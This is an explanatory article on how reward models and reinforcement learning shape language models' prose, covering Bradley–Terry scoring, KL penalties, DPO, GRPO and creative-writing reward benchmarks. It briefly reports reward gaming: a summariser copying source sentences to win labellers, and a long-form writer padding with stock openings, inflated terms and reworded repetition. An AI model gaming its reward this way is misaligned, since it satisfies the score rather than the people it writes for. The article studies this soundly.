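# How reinforcement learning from a reward model shapes what a language model writes

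## What the pretrained model, the reward model and the fine-tuning step each do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a story is vivid or a reply tactful. People, or a second language model in their place, compare texts. A reward model learns to predict which text they will prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its texts score well with the reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined these steps at OpenAI, starting from a pretrained language model.

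The pretrained model determines how likely each text is before fine-tuning. The reward model ranks texts by giving each one a score. The fine-tuning step moves probability from low-scoring texts to high-scoring ones, and a penalty usually limits how far the probabilities can move from their starting values.

### Text as a draw from a distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

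P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a continuation of 24 tokens can take more than 10¹¹² forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and the model assigns them probabilities close to zero. The software generates text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The same prompt therefore leads to a different story each time, and what the model produces is strictly a probability distribution over possible texts.

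A setting called temperature changes the draw. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. Dividing all the logits by a number T sharpens the resulting probabilities when T is below 1 and flattens them when T is above 1. Take an invented model with three ways to go on from "The house had stood empty for":

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| years | 78% | 60% | 47% |
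| weeks | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| generations | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Lower temperatures tend to give better text but less variety, as *Toward Improving Coherence and Diversity of Slogan Generation* (2021) notes. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that searching for the most likely text produces repetition and generic wording, while unrestricted sampling sometimes picks very unlikely tokens, whose probabilities the model estimates poorly. Common remedies exclude these tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability.

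Temperature changes a token's probability based only on how likely the token already was, so a fresh image and a mistake that start out equally likely stay equally likely. Preference training can make the image more likely than the mistake, because it changes the model's underlying probabilities in response to a judgement on the whole text.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, treats a prompt as the beginning of a document. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text that resembled scraps of a web page, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), answered the same prompt in two sentences and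 stopped. Both models had learned the fact, but the later training changed which continuation the model produced by default.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

A short program can grade a model's answer to a question such as 17 × 24. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical reward of this kind, in which the program extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

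A request for the opening paragraph of a story set in a lighthouse has no single correct answer to compare a model's output against. Many openings would do, and competent readers disagree about which is best. Ziegler and colleagues measured this disagreement among themselves. When they each picked the most cheerful of four continuations, they agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time. The continuations all came from one model and were often similar, which made the choice harder, but the low agreement still limits how exact any training signal built from such choices can be. The team asked for choices rather than scores because, in early trials, people could not give consistent fine-grained scores to single texts.

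Many requests call for both qualities that can be checked and qualities that are a matter of taste. Lambert reproduces a rubric, or list of criteria, for a prompt that asks a museum curator to propose five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. A grader can count the artefacts and check that each comes from a different culture, but whether the language is engaging is a matter of taste. The same texts can also score differently on the two kinds of quality. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the company's model with a rival on several hundred fiction prompts, and the DeepSeek model wins 61% of the comparisons on following instructions and 81% on writing quality.

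### The usual order of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it learns from good and bad prose in whatever proportions the data contain.

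Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. The model now trains on prompts with example responses, and developers usually count only its errors on the response. After this stage, it answers questions where the base model might have continued with more questions. SFT raises the probability of the example responses, token by token, but provides no information about which responses to avoid or whether one response is better than another.

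Developers train the reward model on preference pairs. In the standard method, as described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model produces two responses to each prompt and a person marks the better one. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and it is trained to give the preferred response a higher number than the other.

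In the last stage the language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. The score belongs to the response as a whole. The algorithm seeks the highest value of

average reward − β · KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is a frozen copy of the model as it stood when this stage began, usually the SFT model. The second term charges the tuned model for moving away from that copy, and β sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a restraint the language model could settle on a single high-scoring answer.

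### Measuring how far a model has moved

The KL in this formula stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, its definition is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose a reference model opens half its stories with weather and half with dialogue, and the tuned model opens 90% with dialogue and 10% with weather. The divergence of the tuned model from the reference model is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. If β is 0.1, the penalty for the change is 0.037 points of reward, so the change is worth making only if it raises the average score by more than that.

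The order of the two distributions matters. With P and Q swapped, the same example gives 0.511. RLHF normally takes the average over the tuned model's own texts, which is known as reverse KL. Lambert points out that this makes the penalty large when the tuned model favours something that the reference model gave a low probability. The penalty for omissions is much smaller. If the tuned model in the example dropped weather altogether, the penalty would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and could go no higher. If it took a kind of opening that the reference model used once in a thousand stories and used it in half of them, the penalty would be 2.76 nats. Repeating one exact text would still bring a large penalty, because any particular text of some length has a minute probability under the reference model and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability.

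Developers can't add up the terms for every possible text, so they estimate the divergence from samples, as Shah and colleagues explain. The tuned model generates texts, both models assign a probability to each one, and the average difference between the log-probabilities is the estimate.

### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, the tuned model's probability for the response over the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore substitutes this expression for the reward and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the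 probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is largest when the current ratios rank the pair in the wrong order. The model does not have to generate any responses during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, discussing later practice, thinks reinforcement learning still tends to produce the better model, though he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring new responses as the model changes.

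### The first case: cheerful and descriptive prose

Ziegler and colleagues began with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books. They had it continue excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens for another 24 tokens, at a temperature of 0.7. Labellers at Scale AI saw four continuations of each excerpt and chose the best. Their instructions were to reward "positive and happy" text for one model and "vividly descriptive" text for another.

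For the main result, the reward model for each style was trained on 5,000 such choices. It then scored about two million continuations during reinforcement learning, or about 400 for every human choice. On 1,024 new excerpts, each judged by a majority of three labellers, people preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Raising the number of choices to 20,000 brought no clear gain. The team also tried replacing the human choices with a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier in 77% of cases, so the qualities that make a story cheerful evidently differ from those that make a review favourable.

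Labellers judged style, and the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They adjusted β during training to reach a divergence of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Both are large shifts for continuations of two dozen tokens. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the tuned model was about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the reference model, and at 6 nats it was about 400 times as likely.

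One excerpt illustrates the shift. Three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is reading papers. The untuned model continued with an introduction, a request to speak to an officer and an offer of help. The tuned model's three continuations have a man turning to the visitors with a smile, a constable who stands up and smiles, and a man who "smiled at them and waved them in". Each is a fair answer to the instruction, but all three use the same idea. Three samples prove little about the model as a whole, and the team did not measure variety.

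Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the preference figures, which is that the people who judged the result came from the same pool as the people whose choices trained it. High preference rates can therefore reflect the judges' habits as much as the quality of the text, as the team's parallel experiment on summaries suggests. With 60,000 choices, the tuned model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The team also suspected that some labellers looked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

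### What has changed since

Lambert credits the 2019 work with establishing much of the field's vocabulary, and he treats OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, as the template for the three-step recipe of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward model and reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 SFT examples, most written by people. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by other models, then about a million preference pairs and a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

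Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Bias may be the worse fault for writing, because noise averages out over many pairs, but a shared bias affects every pair and carries over into the reward. Rubrics have become another source of reward for open-ended tasks. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a small model, trained on 19,000 pairs of prompts and rubrics, that writes new criteria for each writing request.

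The order of the stages has also become less fixed. Olmo 3 uses DPO for its preference stage, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. DeepSeek R1's final stage combines checkable reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. For several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, developers first trained about ten specialist models, then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' probabilities on text that the single model generated. If this procedure includes a reward model for prose, it may influence the final model only indirectly, through a specialist. Most leading companies do not publish their full procedure. Because procedures differ, a finding about one may not apply to another, and it matters which stages a study's models went through.

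All these methods make some texts more likely and others less likely, and the second effect is hard to see. A person who reads one response can tell whether it is good, but the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* notes that a loss of variety shows up only across a whole body of outputs, which a casual user never reads. Someone who read a single police-station scene with a pleasant constable would have no reason to notice that other kinds of constable were missing.

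## How a reward model scores writing

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, but the people who label preference pairs only choose between texts. Most reward models turn these choices into numbers with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every text has a hidden score r. The chance that a reader chooses text A over text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

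P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A score gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring text will be chosen 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88% and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

Nobody observes these scores directly. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices it predicts resemble the choices people made. For each preference pair the loss, as Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, wrote it for a reward model that judges stories, is

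L = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as above. If the model currently scores the chosen story 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen story 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong story, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect.

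Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt would change neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. A score of 4 for a lighthouse story and 2 for a eulogy therefore doesn't mean that the story is better, because no reader compared the two. Adding a constant to the scores for one prompt also doesn't change which responses to that prompt are worth making more likely under the penalised objective. The size of the differences does matter, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the KL penalty.

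The gap between two scores also reflects how many readers prefer one text, rather than how much better it is. If 95 readers in 100 find one story slightly better than another, the best-fitting gap is 2.9. If 60 love the first story and 40 can't stand it, the gap is 0.4.

### One score for many readers

Suppose that 60% of readers prefer spare prose and 40% prefer ornate prose. The reward model best fits their choices by scoring spare prose higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It has no information about who is reading, so it gives spare prose the higher score for everyone. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the majority's preference. With β at 0.1, the exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of spare prose by about 58, so if the reference model writes in each style half the time, the trained model would write spare prose 98% of the time.

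Real readers divide in this way. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated how much weight each reader gave to features of a text, then sorted the readers into two groups by those weights. Most of the literary critics fell into the same group, while a set of readers that included writing students was split more evenly between the two.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which instructions the judge followed. The paper proves that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks texts by Borda count, a voting rule that, in the paper's version, scores each text by its average probability of winning against the alternatives.

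The fitted score therefore does not reflect how strongly judges prefer one text to another. Suppose the 60% in the example rate spare prose 6 out of 10 and ornate prose 5, while the 40% rate them 1 and 9. The average rating is 4.0 for spare prose and 6.6 for ornate prose, yet the fitted score still favours spare prose. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from comparisons alone. The fitted score and the average rating give the same ranking when judges differ only by random noise that affects every text alike, but differences of taste affect particular kinds of writing. The average rating is not always a better guide, because it could let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

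A style can also get the highest score because few people object to it. For example, 55% of readers might rank clipped prose first, plain prose second and ornate prose last, while the other 45% rank plain first, ornate second and clipped last. Clipped prose then beats plain prose by 55 to 45 in a direct comparison. But every reader prefers plain prose to ornate prose, so plain prose has an average win rate of 72.5%, against 55% for clipped prose. The fitted score is therefore highest for plain prose, although a majority prefers clipped prose.

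As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each text. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance, and a high variance indicates that judges are likely to differ on the text. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies, where some labels recorded which reply was more helpful and others which was more harmless. The model was not given the kind of each label. When they trained it on only one kind, differences between replies accounted for 89% (helpful) or 77% (harmless) of the variation in predicted scores. The figure fell to 53% when they trained it on both, which showed that the method could detect the conflict between the two kinds of label.

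The team then ranked replies by the low end of their predicted range. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version that used the low end. This method suits safety better than fiction, where it would penalize any story that some readers love and others dislike.

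### Three designs

The simplest reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number as the score. Fein and colleagues used one with about 8 billion parameters and trained all its weights on the Bradley–Terry loss. The model reads a prompt and one story and returns the score in one pass. This takes little enough compute to repeat millions of times during reinforcement learning, and the model can pick up qualities that nobody has managed to describe. But developers can't see what the score is based on. If readers tended to choose longer stories, for example, the model may have learned to reward length. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes existing reward models for stories because they don't explain why one story is better than another.

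A **generative reward model** is a language model that keeps its ability to write. It reads one or two stories, writes a critique, and then gives a score or a preference. Some versions omit the critique and output only the letter A or B. A developer can train the model on human choices or give instructions to an existing one. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) takes the second approach, prompting Claude Opus 4.1 to write a detailed critique that cites specifics from the story, then give a score precise enough for a difference of 1 or 2 points to be meaningful. Under the prompt's criteria, a great story must be coherent and technically sound unless it departs from this deliberately, and clichés and explicit philosophical musings count against it.

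A developer can change such a taste by editing a paragraph, without collecting new labels. People can also check the judge's critique, and they need to, because a judge can pick the better story for a bad reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators compared the two responses in each pair and wrote down their assessments, which a language model condensed into a checklist. A second language model then counted how many of the checklist's points appeared in the judge's critique.

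Judges of this kind use more compute, since they write many tokens for every verdict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) examined two small model families and found that training after pretraining led them, as judges, to favour longer stories and one of the two answer positions. Their judgements of which story was "more creative" also lost any stable meaning. The usual precaution against position effects is to show each pair in both orders, as Fein and colleagues did with their untrained judges.

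Developers also have to choose between scoring stories one at a time and comparing them. *UniCreative* (2026) argues for comparison, on the grounds that "8 out of 10" has no fixed meaning without another text beside it. Its pairwise judge, which writes a critique before choosing, matched human choices 80.7% of the time. But a comparison doesn't give a story a score, so developers who use comparisons in reinforcement learning have to compare each new story with others and convert the results into a reward.

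With a rubric, a developer lists separate criteria for good writing, such as pacing or freshness of imagery. A language model scores a story on each one, and a formula combines the scores. Developers can see where a story lost points and change how much each criterion counts. The method assumes that people can put into words what makes writing good, and that a language model can recognise it from the description.

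Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. One task was to predict which stories on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts, had received many upvotes. Several algorithms proposed criteria that might separate popular stories from unpopular ones. A language model scored every story on each criterion, and a second model learned to combine the most useful scores into a prediction. The strongest criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, sentences that read smoothly aloud, and small tensions that make a reader want to continue. For comparison, the team trained a model directly on the stories and votes.

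The team measured each method by the chance that it ranked a random popular story above a random unpopular one, where guessing gives 0.5. The rubric reached 0.607 with 8 criteria and 0.665 with 144, and the team estimated that adding more would raise it to at most 0.668. The model trained directly on the text reached 0.79. Some of that lead came from cues unrelated to quality, and correcting for them lowered the model's score to about 0.73.

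Spangher and colleagues conclude that criteria capture only 57% of the preference that readers of crowd-rated stories share. That percentage matches the uncorrected score of 0.79. The same calculation with 0.73 gives about 72%, so the criteria may miss less of the shared preference than the team concludes. They still missed some of it when the team improved their wording or estimated what a better judge would add.

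Across all the fields in the study, two annotators looked at texts that the trained model rated highly but the rubric did not. They often found clear writing, a twist or a new idea. People could name these qualities but had trouble describing them in the detail a rubric needs. A judge also can't tell from a story alone whether its idea is new, because that depends on what else people have written.

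How well the rubric does depends on whose taste it has to match. It did as well as the trained model on stories that editors or other experts had chosen for best-of lists. Spangher and colleagues found a similar pattern across the fields they studied, with experts' selections the easiest to reduce to criteria and crowd votes the hardest.

### How often the scores match people's choices

Researchers test a reward model on comparisons it did not see in training and count how often it ranks the preferred text first. Fein and colleagues built such a test from Reddit votes. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a mix of model and student judgements, and *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on trained annotators working in English and Chinese.

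| Test | Whose judgement | Task | Best existing model | Best model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | 1 of 2 stories | 73% | 78% |
| Xia and colleagues | Four language models and students of English | 1 of 4 stories | 66% | 75% |
| Ying and colleagues | 11 trained annotators | 1 of 2 texts | 82% English, 73% Chinese | none |

A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time with two texts and 25% with four, so the percentages in different rows can't be compared directly.

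#### LitBench and Reddit votes

LitBench takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts. The training set has 43,827 pairs, all from before 2023. The test set has 2,480 pairs of later stories, which were less likely to be in the models' pretraining data.

Raw votes are a poor guide to quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered heavily. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the votes within a pair had to differ by at least 25%. The preferred story had to be the one posted later, so that it had not won just by being visible for longer. Readers had favoured the longer story in 65% of cases, so the researchers also removed pairs until the preferred story was the longer one only half the time. The filtering helped, since a small reward model trained on far more pairs but without some of these filters reached only 65 to 70% on the same test.

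One prompt asked for a story with a twist in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer steps through velvet curtains, performs, bows to applause and then, in the twist, starts to wash her hair. The researchers read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had this kind of surprise or joke, while many of the losers felt dry or were confusing. Grammatical errors seldom determined which story won.

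The scalar model and the generative model that output only a letter both reached 78%. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and several small open models scored between 56% and 60%. These models date from early 2025, so the scores for untrained judges are out of date, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the trained designs.

In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores stories written by a language model, but the stories in LitBench were written by people. Fein and colleagues therefore also tested their scalar reward model on generated stories. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then selected the highest- and lowest-scoring story from each set of 64. When 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, they chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, which is weak for a comparison between the two extremes of 64 stories.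 Part of the fall from 78% may be because stories by one model are more alike than stories by many people, and part because the readers were no longer Reddit voters.

#### StoryAlign and the preference for machine prose

Xia and colleagues gave reward models a premise and four stories, and counted how often the best story received the highest score. In 509 of the test's 1,133 items, a person wrote one of the stories, and annotators confirmed that it was the best of the four. Language models wrote all the stories in the remaining items. Four other language models ranked these stories, and students of English checked the ranking, or ranked the stories themselves where the models disagreed.

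Four of the eight existing scalar models scored below 25%, worse than guessing, apparently because they rate machine-written stories above human ones. Similarly, a common method of scoring stories with a language model picked the right story in 94% of the items where models wrote every story, but in only 54% of the items that included a human one. The 94% figure warrants some caution because language models also helped decide the right answers for those items.

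The team's own reward model reached 75% after training on about 100,000 pairs. An early version, trained only on pairs of a human story and a machine story, scored below 30%. The researchers suspect that it had learned superficial signs of human authorship. They then used pairs with less obvious differences, such as a human story and a version of it that they had a language model make worse. They also asked annotators to rank 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. The story their model scored highest was ranked below a rival model's top choice in fewer than 30% of cases.

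#### Beyond Correctness and the value of a critique

Many preference datasets contain pairs in which one response has an error, so a reward model can score well by detecting errors. Ying and colleagues tried to build a dataset without such pairs. Twenty language models wrote responses to requests in eight broad genres, from poems to product reviews, and an automatic filter discarded those with serious mistakes. Annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The final set has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

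Four existing scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing. None of them specialised in creative writing, and one was built for mathematics. Fourteen language models that judged without special training averaged 53.9%. A generative reward model that reasons before it decides scored 81.8%, and Ying and colleagues suggest that judging style may require such reasoning.

The evidence for that suggestion is thin. The 81.8% is one model's score in English. Two other generative models of the same family scored 56.8% and 62.5%, and the average over all three models and both languages is about 65%. The best and worst models both have 7 billion parameters and write out their reasoning, so neither size nor written reasoning explains the 25-point gap between them in English. Among the untrained judges, those built for reasoning did no better than the others.

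LitBench offers a cleaner comparison, because Fein and colleagues trained generative judges on the same stories with and without written reasoning. Adding the reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. The judges had learned to reason from explanations written by GPT-4.1, so those explanations, rather than reasoning itself, may have caused the drop. The evidence so far is clearer for training on relevant human choices than for asking a judge to write a critique.

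The data in Beyond Correctness have other weaknesses. The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Two unrelated scalar models also have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a clerical error. Leaving both out would raise the scalar average only to 54.7%. The paper stresses how much a model's accuracy varies by genre, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poems but 35% on English scripts. However, most of the script percentages are consistent with a sample of only 23 pairs, so some of that variation is probably chance.

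#### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

When readers disagree, no reward model can match all of their choices. If 60% of readers prefer one story to another, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will match a randomly picked reader only 60% of the time. An accuracy of 60% could therefore be excellent if each label records one person's choice, but poor if each label records the combined choice of many.

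LitBench's labels combine many votes, and its filters removed the pairs with the closest votes. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and their scores differed by at least a point. Both tests therefore leave out many pairs on which people would disagree, so a good judge should score well above the 60% agreement that Ziegler and colleagues found among themselves when choosing between four short continuations. The scalar models' 52.7% is thus hard to explain by disagreement among readers. The crowd workers' 56.4% is harder to interpret, because it counts individual choices between stories on which the workers may have disagreed.

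Experts may agree with each other more closely than crowds do. Fein and colleagues cite research from 1982 in which expert readers largely agreed on how to rank creative prose and poetry. But none of the three tests takes its labels from professional writers. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) comes closer. It describes a reward model trained on the preferences implied by edits to a text. The model reached 74% on the paper's own benchmark, and nine professional writers checked the results.

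These specialised models don't transfer well. Xia and colleagues ran the edit-trained model on their four-story test, where it scored 24%, about the same as guessing. Fein and colleagues ran their best model on five sets of comparisons that the edit-based project had released. It scored 67% on one of them and between 47% and 54% on the rest. The tests differ in their material as well as their judges, since one set of labels concerns changes to a draft and the others concern whole stories. Still, a reward model that predicts one group's choices well may be nearly useless for another group or another kind of text.

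## How the training loop changes the text, and what it has gained on writing tasks

Reinforcement learning uses a reward model's scores to adjust the language model, known as the policy, in many small updates. The writing systems described below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them.

### One update, step by step

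Suppose a prompt asks for a short ghost story. The model writes four, and the reward model scores them 2, 3, 3 and 6. GRPO converts each score R into an advantage A, which measures how far the story stands above or below its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update makes the tokens of the fourth story more likely and those of the other three less likely, with the strongest push against the story that scored 2.

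The policy gradient gives the direction of the update:

∇J = average over sampled responses of A(y) · Σₜ ∇ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

J is the average reward, x is the prompt, and π is the probability the model assigns to each response token yₜ, given the tokens before it. ∇ is the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Because the model draws its tokens at random, the algorithm can't directly calculate how a small change in the parameters would alter the score, but it can calculate how the change would alter each token's probability. The formula uses only that and the advantage.

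The size of one update can be calculated for the invented model that continued "The house had stood empty for" with "years" (60%), "weeks" (30%) or "generations" (10%). Suppose the fourth story used "generations" and training adjusts the three logits directly, with a step size of 0.1. One update raises the probability of "generations" to 12.3% and lowers that of "years" to 57.5%. If the worst story had used "generations" instead, the word's probability would have fallen to 8.8%. A real model uses the same parameters for every sentence it writes, so an update also changes the probabilities of words in other stories.

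Shah and colleagues note that subtracting a baseline, such as the group's mean, makes the updates less noisy without changing the best possible model. Without a baseline, all four stories would have positive scores, and the update would make all of them more likely, including the weak ones. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the score.

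Both algorithms limit how much the model can learn from one batch of responses. Once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value when the model wrote the batch, moving it further in the same direction brings no more gain. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sets this limit at 20% for a model that writes texts of up to 14,000 tokens.

The KL penalty counteracts the push from the scores. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward. If the fourth story is 10 nats more likely under the current model than under the reference model and β is 0.1, its score falls from 6 to 5. GRPO instead makes the penalty a separate term in the training objective. Shah and colleagues show that the usual estimate of this term gives the wrong gradient on average, so GRPO doesn't quite optimise the penalised objective. In their experiments on mathematics problems, training with the usual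 estimate was stable, but training with the correct gradient produced better models. Wu and colleagues removed the penalty by setting β to zero.

GRPO's advantages also discard the overall scale of the differences between scores. Scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.4 produce the same four advantages as 2, 3, 3 and 6. Four stories with nearly equal scores therefore push the model as hard as four with very different scores, and more of that push is likely to be noise. A story can also have a positive advantage without being good. A story that scores 3 has an advantage of −0.33 in the example, but it would have +1.41 if the others had scored 1, 2 and 2.

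If all four scores are equal, the group provides no training signal. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards groups whose scores are all very high or all very low, and groups in which every response breaks the prompt's rules, then draws new prompts to replace them.

### One score for every token

The reward model scores the whole story, so every token in the fourth story receives the same advantage of +1.67. Suppose this story opens at dawn, has a narrator with a dead brother and ends on a frightening line. That line may be the only reason for the high score, but the update also makes dawn openings and narrators with dead brothers more likely.

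These errors cancel over many groups if a habit is equally common in strong and weak stories, but not if the reward model gives higher scores to the habit itself or to something it tends to accompany. Wu and colleagues observed several such habits during training. Their model adopted stock openings such as "Early morning...", inserted impressive-sounding terms that the meaning didn't call for, and repeated earlier passages with slight rewording to reach the required length. The team attributes these habits to biases and gaps in its reward models. Because each text received a single score, the algorithm also couldn't reward the rest of a story without rewarding its opening.

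The length of a story affects how strongly the update acts on each token. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GRPO that averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 2,000-token story counts half as much as one in a 1,000-token story with the same advantage. As a result, the algorithm discourages each token of a weak story less when the story is long.

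Developers can correct the score for faults they know how to detect. Liao and colleagues use a second model to check whether a response follows the prompt's rules, such as a word limit. If it doesn't, they subtract just enough from its score to leave it a set margin below the group's new mean. Suppose the ghost story that scored 6 is too long and the margin is 1. Subtracting 4.67 leaves scores of 2, 3, 3 and 1.33, with a mean of 2.33, so the update now favours the two stories that scored 3. This works for a word limit because a model can check it, but nobody has a comparable test for a dull opening.

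Spreading the credit can also help when a model writes a plan before its story. The story's score reinforces the plan too, so developers don't need people to judge plans.

### Rare text

The policy gradient averages over responses that the model wrote, so training can directly reinforce only what the model happens to sample. Suppose that the model tells a ghost story through a series of repair invoices once in 10,000 samples. In 8,000 draws, such as eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the probability that the device appears at all is

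1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A device that the model uses in one story out of ten would appear about 800 times in the same run. To be reinforced, the rare device also has to appear in a story that scores above its group's average. A single appearance would have little effect, because even if the update doubled the device's probability, the model would use it in only one story out of 5,000. Jia and colleagues draw 16 responses to each prompt, so a device this rare would appear in about one group out of 625.

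Training can still make a rare device more common indirectly. Suppose that one story in 100 begins as a business letter, and one in 100 of those uses the invoices. If the reward model scores business letters highly and training raises them to half of all stories, the invoices will appear in one story out of 200, or about 40 times in 8,000 draws. The algorithm then has examples to compare. SFT doesn't depend on such luck, because developers can put the device into the example texts.

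### Gains that human readers found

The strongest results in human evaluations come from the storytelling system in *Rewarding Creativity*. Its developers started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, trained it further on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, and then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. The model had to continue a story, given character profiles, the plot so far and an outline.

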